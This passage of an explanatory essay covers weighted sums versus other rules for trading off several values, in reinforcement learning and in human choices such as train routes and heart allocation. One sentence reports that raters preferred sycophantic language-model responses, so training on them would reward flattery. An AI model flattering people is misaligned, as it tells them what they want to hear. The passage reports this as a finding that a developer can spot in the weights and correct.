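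Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to one of three places. One has plenty of one mineral, another has plenty of a second mineral, and the third has a little of both. The owner might prefer the third place because it partly satisfies clients who want different minerals. But if it has too little of each, no pair of prices makes it the most profitable, so an owner who chooses it isn't maximising a weighted sum.

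### Supported and unsupported options

On a graph, maximising a weighted sum means pushing one of its straight indifference lines outwards, without turning it, until it is about to leave the last option behind. The *convex hull* of the options is the region made up of the options and all their weighted averages. Here it is a triangle, and the line always stops at the outer edge, which runs from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The option (4, 4) is the triangle's inner corner, behind that edge. (Researchers in reinforcement learning often use "convex hull" for just the policies that are best under some weights, as in ethical embedding.)

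A Pareto-optimal option is *supported* if some positive weights make it best or tied for best, and *unsupported* if none do. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses these definitions and credits the weighted-sum method to Zadeh (1963). *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) also distinguishes supported options at the corners of the hull from those between corners. The table adds two more options so that it shows every type.

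| Option | Type | Weight on the first value that makes it best |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | Supported, at a corner | 0.5 or more |
| (0, 10) | Supported, at a corner | 0.5 or less |
| (3, 7) | Supported, between corners | Exactly 0.5, tied with both corners |
| (4, 4) | Unsupported | None |
| (3, 3) | Not Pareto-optimal, since (4, 4) is better on both values | None |

These facts have been known for decades. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) cites Geoffrion (1968) for the link between maximising a weighted sum and Pareto-optimality. It cites Koski (1985) and Das and Dennis (1997) for the limitation that no weighted sum can select a Pareto-optimal option if some average of other options is better. Peter Vamplew and colleagues raised the same problem for reinforcement learning in 2008.

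### Randomised policies

An agent that can choose at random has more options. A fair coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) has average scores of (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both values. If options are judged by their average scores, (4, 4) is no longer Pareto-optimal, so a designer loses nothing by using a weighted sum that can't select it.

The same thing happens to every unsupported option. For any option in a finite set, either some positive weights make it the best, or some random mixture of the others is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. This is another theorem of the alternative, like the one for testing a list of choices. Vamplew and colleagues used it in 2009 with *mixture policies*, in which the agent picks one of several deterministic policies at random, with fixed probabilities.

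An agent that acts repeatedly can sometimes get the benefit of a mixture without randomness. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White (1982) in which the agent chooses at every step between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. Always choosing (1, 1) gives a return of (10, 10), and always choosing (3, 0) gives (30, 0). Alternating between (3, 0) and (0, 3) gives about (15.8, 14.2), which is better than (10, 10) on both values.

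Taking turns isn't always possible. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) describes a problem in which the first action determines all the costs that follow. An agent can split the expected costs equally between the two objectives only by choosing that action at random.

Randomising can also be unacceptable. Roijers and colleagues doubt that a doctor should flip a coin to decide a patient's treatment, and Hayes and colleagues rule out any reservoir policy that has some chance of opening the gates and flooding the town below. If the agent has to be deterministic, there may again be Pareto-optimal policies that no weighting selects. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, using only a single state and a single step.

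### Why every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighting

In a Markov decision process, the expected returns of all policies, including random ones, form a convex set. This means that the average of any two achievable returns is also achievable. The reason is that returns depend on a policy only through how often it leads to each combination of state and action:

expected return on a value = sum over all states and actions of (how often the pair occurs × its reward on that value)

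"How often" here means an expected count in which later steps count for less. If a car's expected counts are 3 for a motorway stretch and 2 for a side road, with rewards of (−1, −4) and (−2, −1) each time, its expected return is 3(−1, −4) + 2(−2, −1) = (−7, −14). Averaging the counts of two policies therefore averages their expected returns on every value at once.

No count can be negative, and the agent must leave each state as often as it arrives there, after allowing for where it starts and for discounting. These conditions are linear, so an average of two possible lists of counts also satisfies them. For each list that satisfies them, there is a single policy that produces it by taking each action, in each state, in proportion to its count. The possible lists therefore form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and so do the expected returns. In both shapes,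 each corner can be produced by a deterministic policy.

If a return P is Pareto-optimal, no achievable return is better than P on every value. On a graph with two values, the points that are better on both fill the quarter of the plane above and to the right of P. This quarter and the set of achievable returns are both convex and don't overlap, so a straight line through P can separate them. The line can't slope upwards, because it would then cut through the better points. It therefore corresponds to non-negative weights, and P has the highest total under them.

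If the achievable returns form a convex set with flat sides, every Pareto-optimal point maximizes a weighted sum with strictly positive weights, but if the boundary curves, one weight may have to be zero. For example, if the returns fill the quarter of the unit disc where both values are nonnegative, the point (1, 0) is Pareto-optimal, but any positive weight on the second value gives some other point a higher sum.

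Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out the conditions for the flat-sided case. The process must have finitely many states and actions, later rewards must count for less, and all the values must share the same transition probabilities. Then *stationary* policies, which depend only on the current state, can achieve every expected return that policies with memory can. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove a corresponding result for the long-run average cost per step, assuming that under every stationary policy the agent ends up moving among a single group of connected states.

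Shared transition probabilities are a natural assumption for one agent with several values, but less natural when the objectives belong to people who disagree about how the world works. Such disagreement also causes problems for Harsanyi's theorem. One of Grand-Clément's examples amounts to a game with two buttons. Under one theory, button A ends the game and gives a reward of 1, while button B does nothing. Under the other, B ends the game and gives a reward of 4, while A does nothing. Each step of delay halves a reward's value.

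Pressing A and then B is worth 1 under the first theory and 2 under the second. Pressing B and then A is worth 0.5 and 4. An even chance of either plan is worth 0.75 under the first theory and 3 under the second. A policy without memory keeps pressing A even after A has done nothing. To be worth 0.75 under the first theory, it has to press A 60% of the time, and it is then worth only about 2.29 under the second.

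The returns of policies *with* memory still form a convex set in such cases, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum, though some of the weights may be zero. But finding the best policy for given weights becomes NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

### Ties along a flat side

Every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighting, but many other policies may maximise the same weighting, so the weighting may not single out one policy. For example, the mixture (5, 5) is best only when the weights are equal, and it then ties with (10, 0), (0, 10) and every other mixture of the two. If the weights are unequal, either (10, 0) or (0, 10) is the only best policy.

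*Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) notes that an outcome is uniquely best for some weights exactly when it is a corner of the hull. The hull for a finite decision process has finitely many corners, so a designer who computes one policy for each weighting may see only those corners. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) reports that methods based on linear weights tend to return corners in practice, and that the policies these methods produce can switch abruptly as the weights change.

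An agent whose preferences really are a weighted sum loses nothing from this, since it finds all the tied policies equally good. Someone who wants (7, 3) in particular has a problem, because no weights ask for it. (A constraint can, as when the delivery firm's limit of two incidents required a particular mixture.)

With three values, ties also make parts of the *Pareto front*, the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes, hard to find. Each corner of the front is the best outcome for a whole region of weights. The outcomes along an edge between two corners tie for best only when the weights lie on the border between those corners' regions, and randomly drawn weights almost never do.

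Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, find the front without sampling weights. They prove that neighbouring corners of the front almost always belong to deterministic policies that differ in only one state. Their method solves one ordinary problem to find a first corner, then checks every policy that differs from it in one state. It uses these policies to work out which flat pieces of the front meet at that corner, then repeats the process at the other corners of those pieces. With five states and five actions there are 3,125 deterministic policies, but each has only 20 neighbours to check. The method needs one round per corner, so it is still slow if the front has very many corners.

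Luo and Pappas prove that, for average costs, an agent can reach any point on an edge by randomising in a single state. The probability it needs depends on how often each policy visits that state. If the agent visits it three times as often under one policy as under its neighbour, it must take the first policy's action there 75% of the time to land halfway between their outcomes.

They also prove that an agent with a non-linear rule for combining average costs never needs to mix more deterministic policies than it has objectives, as long as lowering any one cost always counts as an improvement. With two objectives, two policies are enough. The choice of policies and their proportions depends on the rule and can't be determined from weights alone.

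### Tchebycheff scalarisation

*Tchebycheff scalarisation* gives each mixture its own weights. It starts from an ideal point that combines the best achievable score on each value, here (10, 10). For each option, it multiplies the shortfall on each value by that value's weight and keeps only the larger result. It then selects the option for which this number is smallest. With equal weights of 0.5, (4, 4) falls short by 6 on both values and gets 3, while each extreme falls short by 10 on one value and gets 5. The method therefore selects (4, 4) if the agent may not randomise.

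| Weight on the first value | Weighted sum | Tchebycheff, no randomising | Tchebycheff with randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | (3, 7) |
| 0.4 | (0, 10) | (4, 4) | (4, 6) |
| 0.5 | Tie between the extremes | (4, 4) | (5, 5) |
| 0.6 | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | (6, 4) |
| 0.7 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (7, 3) |

Randomising changes the weighted-sum column only at 0.5, where the mixtures also tie. Qiu and colleagues prove that Tchebycheff weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not the agent may randomise, and that for each Pareto-optimal outcome, some choice of weights selects that outcome alone. They therefore recommend the method.

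The basic version can also tie a good option with a worse one. With an ideal of (10, 10) and equal weights, (5, 7) and (5, 5) tie because only the larger shortfall counts. Roijers and colleagues describe a version that breaks such ties by adding a tiny multiple of the total weighted shortfall. Kubo and colleagues instead use a smooth approximation. They prove that, in a finite, discounted decision process, this approximation selects exactly one Pareto-optimal outcome for each set of positive weights, and that the outcome changes gradually with the weights as long as no weight gets too close to zero.

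The weights in a Tchebycheff rule aren't exchange rates, and the rule has its own difficulties. One is that its choice depends on the ideal point. With an ideal of (10, 10) and equal weights, (4, 6) beats (7, 3) because its larger shortfall is 6, while that of (7, 3) is 7. If an option scoring (14, 0) becomes available, the ideal moves to (14, 10). The larger shortfall of (4, 6) is now 10, while that of (7, 3) is still 7, so (7, 3) wins, even though the rule doesn't choose the new option. A designer can prevent this by fixing the ideal in advance, but in large problems the best achievable scores are usually unknown, and Kubo and colleagues have to estimate them from data.

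The rule also can't score each step separately. If the ideal is (3, 3), a step worth (0, 3) followed by one worth (3, 0) reaches it exactly, yet each step on its own falls short by 3 on one value.

### Average scores and single runs

A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) never produces (5, 5). Every run ends at one extreme or the other, and only the average is balanced. Whether the toss is really better than (4, 4) therefore depends on what the agent cares about. Hayes and colleagues distinguish two criteria:

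- **The utility of expected returns** averages the scores over all possible runs and then applies the utility function to the averages. Researchers call this *scalarised expected returns*, or SER.
- **The expected utility of returns** applies the utility function to the scores of each run and then averages the results. Researchers call this *expected scalarised returns*, or ESR.

The two criteria always agree for a weighted sum, because weighting and averaging give the same result in either order, but they can lead to opposite choices for other utility functions. The table uses the product of the two scores, which favours balance between them.

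| Utility function and criterion | Coin toss | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights, either criterion | 5 | 4 |
| Product, utility of expected returns | 5 × 5 = 25 | 16 |
| Product, expected utility of returns | Average of 0 and 0 = 0 | 16 |

Under the expected utility of returns, the utility of a coin toss is the average of its two prizes' utilities, so the toss is never better than the better prize. An agent who judges by this criterion and wants balance in each run should choose (4, 4), which no non-negative weights select. Randomising does not help, so the argument that weighted sums exclude no important outcome fails for exactly the agents who had a reason to want (4, 4).

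Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice of criterion with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, arriving late on some days is acceptable as long as the commuter is usually on time, so average journey times are what matter. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter has to be on time for each journey. A good average also matters little to a patient who will have a treatment only once.

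Applied to the outcomes of single runs, expected utility theory supports only the second criterion. An agent who multiplies the average scores assigns a utility of 0 to each extreme but 25 to the toss between them. This violates the independence axiom, as does Diamond's preference for a fair toss.

The first criterion makes more sense when the same people live with the results of many runs. Over 1,000 coin tosses, the average score on each value will usually be within about 0.3 of 5, so they get something close to (5, 5). But the outcome they care about is then the total over all the runs, and the agent could average exactly (5, 5) by alternating between the extremes.

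Judging each run separately also changes what the agent has to remember. Roijers and colleagues describe an agent whose utility is the lower of its two total scores. In one state, it can earn either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it has already collected (3, 3), it should take (4, 4) and finish with (7, 7). If it has collected (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) and finish with (5, 5), because (4, 4) would leave it with (9, 4). A policy that looks only at the current state can't do both. Stationary policies can match any *expected* return under Grand-Clément's conditions, but that isn't enough for an agent whose utility depends on how the scores combine within each run. With a weighted sum, the agent doesn't need to remember what it has already collected, because that adds the same amount to the weighted total of either option.

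### The dispute over multi-task learning

The same question caused a dispute in *multi-task learning*, where researchers train one neural network to perform several tasks. The usual method minimises a weighted sum of the errors on the tasks. Because improving the network on one task can make it worse on another, researchers had proposed many methods that adjust each training step when tasks conflict. In 2022, Vitaly Kurin and colleagues, and separately Derrick Xin and colleagues, reported that these methods did little or no better than a plain weighted sum trained with comparable care.

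*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) replied with a theoretical analysis of simple linear networks that are too small to fit every task perfectly. The combinations of errors these networks can achieve lie on several curved surfaces. In an example with three tasks, three of these surfaces meet at a Pareto-optimal point where the network does about equally well on every task. The point lies in a valley between the surfaces, so no weights can reach it, just as no weights can reach (4, 4).

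The experiments are compatible with the theory because a comparison that ranks methods by their average score across tasks itself uses a weighted sum, so a method doesn't rank higher for reaching a balanced point with a lower average. Randomising could in principle help here too, since a developer could train several networks and pick one at random for each input. But the developer would have to store all of them, and a user with a single question would still get an answer from a network that may be poor at that task.

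Random policies remove the valleys from the Pareto front in reinforcement learning, but trained agents still often miss parts of it. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this to training. In its tests on simulated control tasks, updates for different objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps. Adding up the objectives before computing the update cancelled 60% to 65% of the learning signal. The paper's method computes a separate update for each objective, limits its size and only then applies the weights. It also penalises the agent for behaving the same way under different weights. The resulting agents covered more of the front than those trained with earlier methods, even though the weights were still linear.

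Limiting each update before weighting it makes the combined update a non-linear function of the original signals, so the improvement doesn't come from a pure weighted sum. Kubo and colleagues attribute more of the problem to linear weights themselves. On eight standard tasks, their smooth Tchebycheff method had the best average rank among recent methods for *hypervolume*, which measures how large a region of outcomes a method's policies match or beat. Both explanations can be true, since cancelled signals make good policies hard to learn, and no set of weights uniquely selects a policy between corners, because it ties with others.

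## How well weighted sums fit real choices

It is hard to test whether people trade values at fixed rates, because weighted sums predict many things well, including choices that people don't make by adding.

### Why crude weights predict well

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an attempt to predict how faculty at the University of Oregon would rate 111 graduate students. The predictions used exam scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college. Statistically fitted weights gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings of students not used in the fitting. Putting the three factors on a common scale and weighting them equally gave a correlation of 0.48. The admissions committee's own judgements had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings, but that comparison covers only 23 of the students.

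An even cruder formula, how often a couple had sex minus how often they argued, separated happy from unhappy couples. Of 30 happy couples, only two argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did.

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing relevant factors and knowing whether each one predicts a better or worse outcome, but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the features they had recorded did. Adding works when a higher score on each factor predicts a better outcome whatever the other scores are, even if the true relationship isn't a straight line. The exact weights often matter little. For two unrelated, normally distributed scores, weights of 1 and 1 put 85% of random pairs of options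 in the same order as weights of 3 and 1. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the figure rises to 91%.

This tolerance also makes it hard to detect people who don't choose by adding values. Suppose an agent ranks options by the lower of two scores, a rule that no weighted sum can represent. If the scores are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, an equally weighted sum still predicts 83% of the agent's choices between random pairs of options. In half of the pairs, one option is better on both values, so the sum always predicts the choice correctly. In the other half, each option is better on one value, and the sum predicts only two-thirds of the choices.

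Psychologists have also fitted weighted sums to experts' judgements. Dawes reports that these models often predict real outcomes better than the experts do, apparently because a formula applies an expert's usual policy without the expert's lapses. Hoffman (1960) called such a model *paramorphic*, meaning that it simulates the expert's judgements even though the expert may not be computing a weighted sum.

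Dawes knew of only one published study in which most judges predicted better than the models of their own judgements. Loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and 77% of the officers did better than their models. Goldberg (1976) then changed only the scale of the models' inputs, by transforming the skewed financial ratios, and 72% of the models did better than their loan officers.

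We can say that a weighted sum beats an expert when there is a right answer, such as whether a firm went bankrupt. A person's choice between time and comfort usually has no right answer. When a weighted sum disagrees with the person's choice, the person may have slipped, or the sum may omit something the person cares about, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which.

### Swiss train passengers

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) applied the linear model to real people. In a Swiss survey, 388 people each chose nine times between two train routes, making 3,492 choices. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort guided the choices. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer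 changes and a shorter interval. In 28% of the comparisons, neither route was better on both, so they let the learning system score comfort freely.

The table shows how well several versions of the model reproduced the choices. Guessing would reproduce half of them. The last column shows how often the learned scores put routes in the right order on each value.

| Version | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Choices reproduced | Correct order (time, cost, comfort) |
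|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the scores first, then one set of weights | Not given | 75.0% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Learn both together, with strict priority for correct scores | 0, 0, 0.99 | 80.7% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| The same, with three groups of people | One set per group | 84.5% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Learn both together, with weak priority for correct scores | 0.15, 0.35, 0.50 | 89.5% | 64%, 90%, 95% |
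| One flexible score without any values | None | 96.4% | About 50% or less |

Taken literally, the weights in the second row mean that Swiss travellers care about almost nothing but comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the system used its freedom in the 28% of comparisons. Its comfort score could depend on all the information it had about a route, including time and cost. If most people took the cheaper route when neither was clearly more comfortable, the system could give that route the higher comfort score. The score would then include trade-offs that the weights should have shown.

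The weights also depend on the units of the scores, which the system can choose, so a weight near zero doesn't show that time hardly matters. The weights in the fourth row come from the same people and the same choices, and would suggest that cost matters a good deal. People often defend linear weights because anyone can read them, but this is an advantage only if someone has checked what each score contains and in what units.

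A good fit also proves less when the scores and weights are learned together. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give an example in which someone prefers the first of three options to the second and the second to the third. If the options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce this ranking. If the third option scores (0.3, 0.7) instead, no weights do, although the options keep the same order on each value. A system that learns both searches for scores that suit a weighted sum. Its success shows that some set of scores makes the choices look linear, but not that people trade minutes for money at a fixed rate.

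Splitting people into three groups gave more believable weights. About 262 people had a weight of 0.92 on comfort, 88 had 0.70 on time, and 38 had 0.89 on cost. The system had no data on why people were travelling, yet 23% of the time group were on business trips, compared with 9% overall. Shoppers made up 16% of the cost group, compared with 8% overall, but in a group of 38 that is a difference of about three people.

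The fit improved only slightly, from 80.7% to 84.5%, which is about one more correctly predicted choice for every three people. Some improvement is likely when each person joins whichever group fits best. Nine choices per person are probably too few to give everyone separate weights. According to Dawes, statistically fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per factor before they predict better than equal weights.

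The last row is the closest the study comes to a direct test of linear weights against a more flexible rule. A single network for everybody reproduced 96.4% of the choices without scoring any values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are too complex for a linear weighting of simple values. They may be right, but they don't report testing the network on choices left out of its training. It has roughly 900 adjustable parameters, so some of its lead of nearly 16 percentage points over the single set of weights may come from memorising the data.

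### Simulated agents that already add

Simulations can't settle how well weighted sums fit real choices if the simulated agents already choose by weighted sums. In their paper on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave simulated firefighters and drivers fixed weights and then tried to recover them. This worked well for the firefighters but only partly for the drivers. In their paper on societies, they took 50 evenly spaced sets of weights, kept those that led to different Pareto-optimal results, and used them to create 15 firefighters and 28 cars. The learned model reproduced 96.8% of the firefighters' comparisons and 90.8% of the cars'.

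These experiments test how well a method finds weights that exist. They can't show whether people have such weights, because they include no agent who ranks options by their worst score or wants a compromise that no weights select. Every car fit the linear assumption exactly, and the model still got about one comparison in eleven wrong, so some of the errors in the Swiss study may come from the learning method rather than the travellers.

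Both papers leave non-linear value systems to later work. In the paper on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues worry that a neural network for combining values would be hard to interpret, and they suggest weights that depend on context. For example, a driver might usually favour efficiency but favour sustainability in densely populated areas. Each set of weights would still be easy to interpret. But a modeller who may add a new context after every surprising choice could fit any set of choices, so the contexts need to be few and fixed in advance.

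### Values that people refuse to trade

Few people would be offended by trading minutes for comfort, but Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, studied values that people don't want to trade, especially for money. For example, Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How serious are expressions of protected values?*, mention people who think no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old-growth forest. According to *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, nobody can draw an indifference curve for such a good, because the rate at which other goods can replace it is infinite.

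An infinite rate suggests lexicographic priority, but Baron and Spranca trace protected values to rules about actions, so people care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. If so, a larger weight on forests would misrepresent these people badly. Someone who refuses to cut down a forest might still refuse if cutting it down would save two others. A weighted sum that counts the amount of forest left standing gives cutting the higher score, by a margin that grows with the weight. To represent the refusal, a modeller would have to score the person's own participation as a separate value.

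People may also object to the offer itself. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues describe experiments in which Tetlock and colleagues (2000) proposed trading *sacred values* for money. A community treats such values as infinitely significant and considers it wrong even to compare them with ordinary goods. Participants responded with moral outrage and "moral cleansing", meaning acts that reaffirm their commitment to the value. A weighted sum cannot represent that reaction because it does not distinguish an insulting offer from a low one.

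Refusals to trade off protected values are often less firm than they sound. People told Baron and Leshner that quantity made no difference to these values, but they expressed them less when the violation was smaller or less probable. When two protected values conflicted, people resolved the conflict much as they would any other, though they tended to feel that such conflicts don't occur in real life. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are unstable and open to challenge, and needn't always prevent analysts from measuring trade-offs.

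Whether people appear indifferent to quantity also depends on how an experimenter measures their preferences. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* reproduced the expected indifference with one method, but its overall findings cast doubt on whether this is a general property of protected values.

The refusals are not necessarily a sign of confusion. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports an experiment on environmental choices that described outcomes either positively or negatively. The wording swayed people with few protected values but not people with strong ones. A preference that changes with the description of the same outcomes doesn't fit a weighted sum or any other ranking of outcomes, so the people with fewer protected values were harder to model in this experiment.

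Even people who are willing to trade one value for another may not do so at a single rate. *Protected values and omission bias* (1999) found that some people would sacrifice a value more readily to prevent losses than to obtain gains. In a weighted sum, raising a value from 3 to 4 adds the same amount to the total whether it averts a loss or brings a gain.

### Trading lives

Some moral trade-offs are orderly but not linear. Guzmán and colleagues (2022) asked people how a country should end a war if bombing more civilians would save more soldiers, and varied the number of civilian deaths needed to save a soldier. Many people chose a compromise. Their answers changed with this number and largely satisfied the axioms of rational choice.

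When one value can be exchanged for another at a fixed rate, a compromise almost never has the highest weighted sum. Suppose every two civilian deaths save three soldiers. If a civilian's life has less than 1.5 times the weight of a soldier's, each additional bombing raises the total until there are no more soldiers to save. If the ratio is above 1.5, the total is highest with no bombing. A rule under which each further death on one side counts for more can represent compromises.

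The American system for allocating donated lungs ranks patients by a weighted sum of attributes such as medical urgency and distance. To set the weights, participants compared two attributes at a time and said which was more important. This kind of question often doesn't account for the range of the scores.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, instead asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible outcomes of the system for allocating hearts. Each outcome had six scores, including the years of life gained per donor, the share of waiting patients who survive for a year, and the transplant rate among patients from disadvantaged communities.

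Zilberstein and colleagues assumed that everyone's preferences were linear to limit the information needed to find the best outcome. They prove that if preferences can take any form in which higher scores are never worse, this information can grow exponentially with the number of scores, even for two people. With linear preferences, about 40 questions per person were enough. The proof does not rule out an intermediate option, an additive model with a separate curve for each score.

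Each participant then answered ten more random questions. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% without the 12 answers of "too close to call". Accuracy rose to 91.2% when Zilberstein and colleagues also accepted errors of up to 0.1 in the difference between two totals. That allowance is generous, because with the average weights the totals can range only from 0.04 to about 0.50. But the questions were hard, because the method scales the outcomes so that none is better than another on every score. This rules out the easy pairs that raise accuracy elsewhere.

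Thirteen participants had also explained their answers in words, so Zilberstein and colleagues tested whether language models could predict answers better than the linear weights. They gave three models each person's earlier answers and explanations. The linear weights predicted 82.3% of these participants' 130 test answers. The best language model predicted 73.1% without the learned weights and 79.2% with them. The difference between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers.

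This is some evidence that the linear model wasn't missing an obvious pattern that people could put into words. It is weaker evidence against curved preferences, because using a language model to read explanations is a poor substitute for fitting a curve. The algorithm had also chosen its earlier questions to estimate linear weights, not to detect departures from linearity.

On average, participants gave a weight of 0.37 to years of life gained, 0.28 to survival on the waiting list, and between 0.04 and 0.12 to each of the other four scores. Zilberstein and colleagues trained a policy to maximise the weighted total and tested it in a simulation based on 2019 records. The policy reached 95% of the total possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current American policy.

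But a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted years to gain reached 92%, although it ignores the other five scores. As with Dawes's students, very different weights gave nearly the same result by the overall measure, but the hearts did not all go to the same people. Under the trained policy, 66.2% of waiting patients from disadvantaged communities received a transplant, compared with 60.8% under the simple rule.

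## The case for and against weighted sums in reinforcement learning

Zilberstein and colleagues assumed linear preferences so that they would need only about 40 questions per person. In reinforcement learning, a weighted sum also saves a lot of computation, which is the best argument for using one.

### Why a weighted sum is easy to train

Suppose an agent receives two rewards at each step t, r₁(t) and r₂(t), and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. The return on the first value is

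G₁ = r₁(0) + γr₁(1) + γ²r₁(2) + …

and likewise for G₂. Weighting the two returns and collecting the terms for each step gives

w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ = [w₁r₁(0) + w₂r₂(0)] + γ[w₁r₁(1) + w₂r₂(1)] + …

The right-hand side is the return from a single reward, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the equation also holds for expected returns. The best policy for the weighted sum is therefore the best policy for an ordinary problem with that single reward.

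Ordinary problems obey the *Bellman equation*. Let R(s, a) be the weighted reward for action a in state s, and V(s) the highest expected total the agent can get from s onwards. Then

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ × the average V of the next state]

An algorithm can find V by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 50 rounds cut it to at most about 0.5% of its original size. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total for each action by trial and error, relies on the same equation. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write the equation for arbitrary weights and prove that V is a piecewise linear function of the weights. In a finite problem, a finite set of policies therefore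 includes an optimal policy for every possible weighting.

The other common argument for weighted sums is that people can read the weights. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, scored a language model's responses on twelve principles, such as factuality and conciseness, and fitted weights to a set of human preferences. Only the score for avoiding sycophancy (flattery and telling people what they want to hear) got a negative weight, because people had tended to prefer the more sycophantic responses. A developer who sees that weight can set it to zero without collecting new data. A single network trained on the same preferences would probably have learned to reward flattery too, but it would have had no separate weight showing this.

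### When a goal reduces to one reward

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Bowling and colleagues asked what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. Their first four conditions are the axioms of expected utility theory, applied to *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions. These four are enough to give every history a utility, and a designer could define the reward for each step as the change in utility that step brings, but this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

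The fifth axiom makes the reward depend on the latest step alone. It requires each possible step t to have a discount γ(t), such that putting t in front of any two histories multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by γ(t). Suppose a coin decides between a good holiday and a bad one, and one of them has to start with an hour's wait. If waiting has a discount of 1, the agent doesn't care which holiday starts with the wait.

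Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward r and discount γ give a utility u with

u(step t, then history h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

and the agent ranks prospects by average utility. This supports using one reward, but it doesn't make the reward a weighted sum of scores on separate values. The reward for a step could be the product of that step's scores, for instance.

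### What one reward cannot express

Skalse and Abate consider rules that rank policies by their expected returns on several values. They show that if a single reward based only on the current state and action ranks all policies the same way as such a rule, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. The weights may be negative.

The reason is that every expected return is a linear function of how often a policy leads to each combination of state and action. If two policies have the same expected return on every value, the rule must rank them equal, so they must also have the same expected return from the single reward. A linear function that stays constant whenever several others do is a weighted sum of those others, plus a constant.

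Any rule that is genuinely non-linear in expected returns is therefore out of reach. Besides lexicographic priority, Skalse and Abate list three cases:

- Ranking by the lowest return, unless the same value has the lowest return under every policy.
- Counting how many values reach a threshold, unless no threshold separates any two policies.
- Maximising one value once another reaches a threshold, unless the two values rank all policies alike, or all policies fall on the same side of the threshold.

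They also prove that a reward of this kind can't make an agent risk-averse in the way that applying a concave function to its total return would. A risk-averse agent might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. This kind of reward also can't, in general, express tasks about what an agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start".

Two assumptions limit the theorem's practical reach. It requires a match on every policy, whereas ethical embedding needs only the right policy to come first. It also keeps the states fixed. If a designer adds the running scores to the state, the agent can receive a single reward at the end of a run, equal to any function of the final scores. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the average of a curved function of the scores isn't a function of their averages.

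Skalse and Abate suggest, as an explanation of the result for the lowest return, that the best action may depend on what the agent has already collected. That is true of single runs, but for expected returns an agent can do just as well without tracking this, by randomizing its choice of action at every step. A single reward can't make such randomizing necessary.

Park and colleagues still use weighted sums to solve this problem. They prove that the highest achievable worst return equals the best weighted total when the weights, which sum to one, are chosen to make that total as small as possible. Take White's example, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1) at each step and a discount of 0.9. If the first weight is w, the best weighted total is the larger of 30w and 30(1 − w). This is smallest at w = 0.5, where it equals 15. Tossing a coin between the first two actions gives an expected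 return of 15 on each value. But an agent trained with those weights may take (3, 0) every time, which also gives a weighted total of 15 but a return of 0 on the second value. Park and colleagues therefore add a small bonus for randomness, which leads the agent to divide its choices about equally between (3, 0) and (0, 3).

### Values with different discount rates

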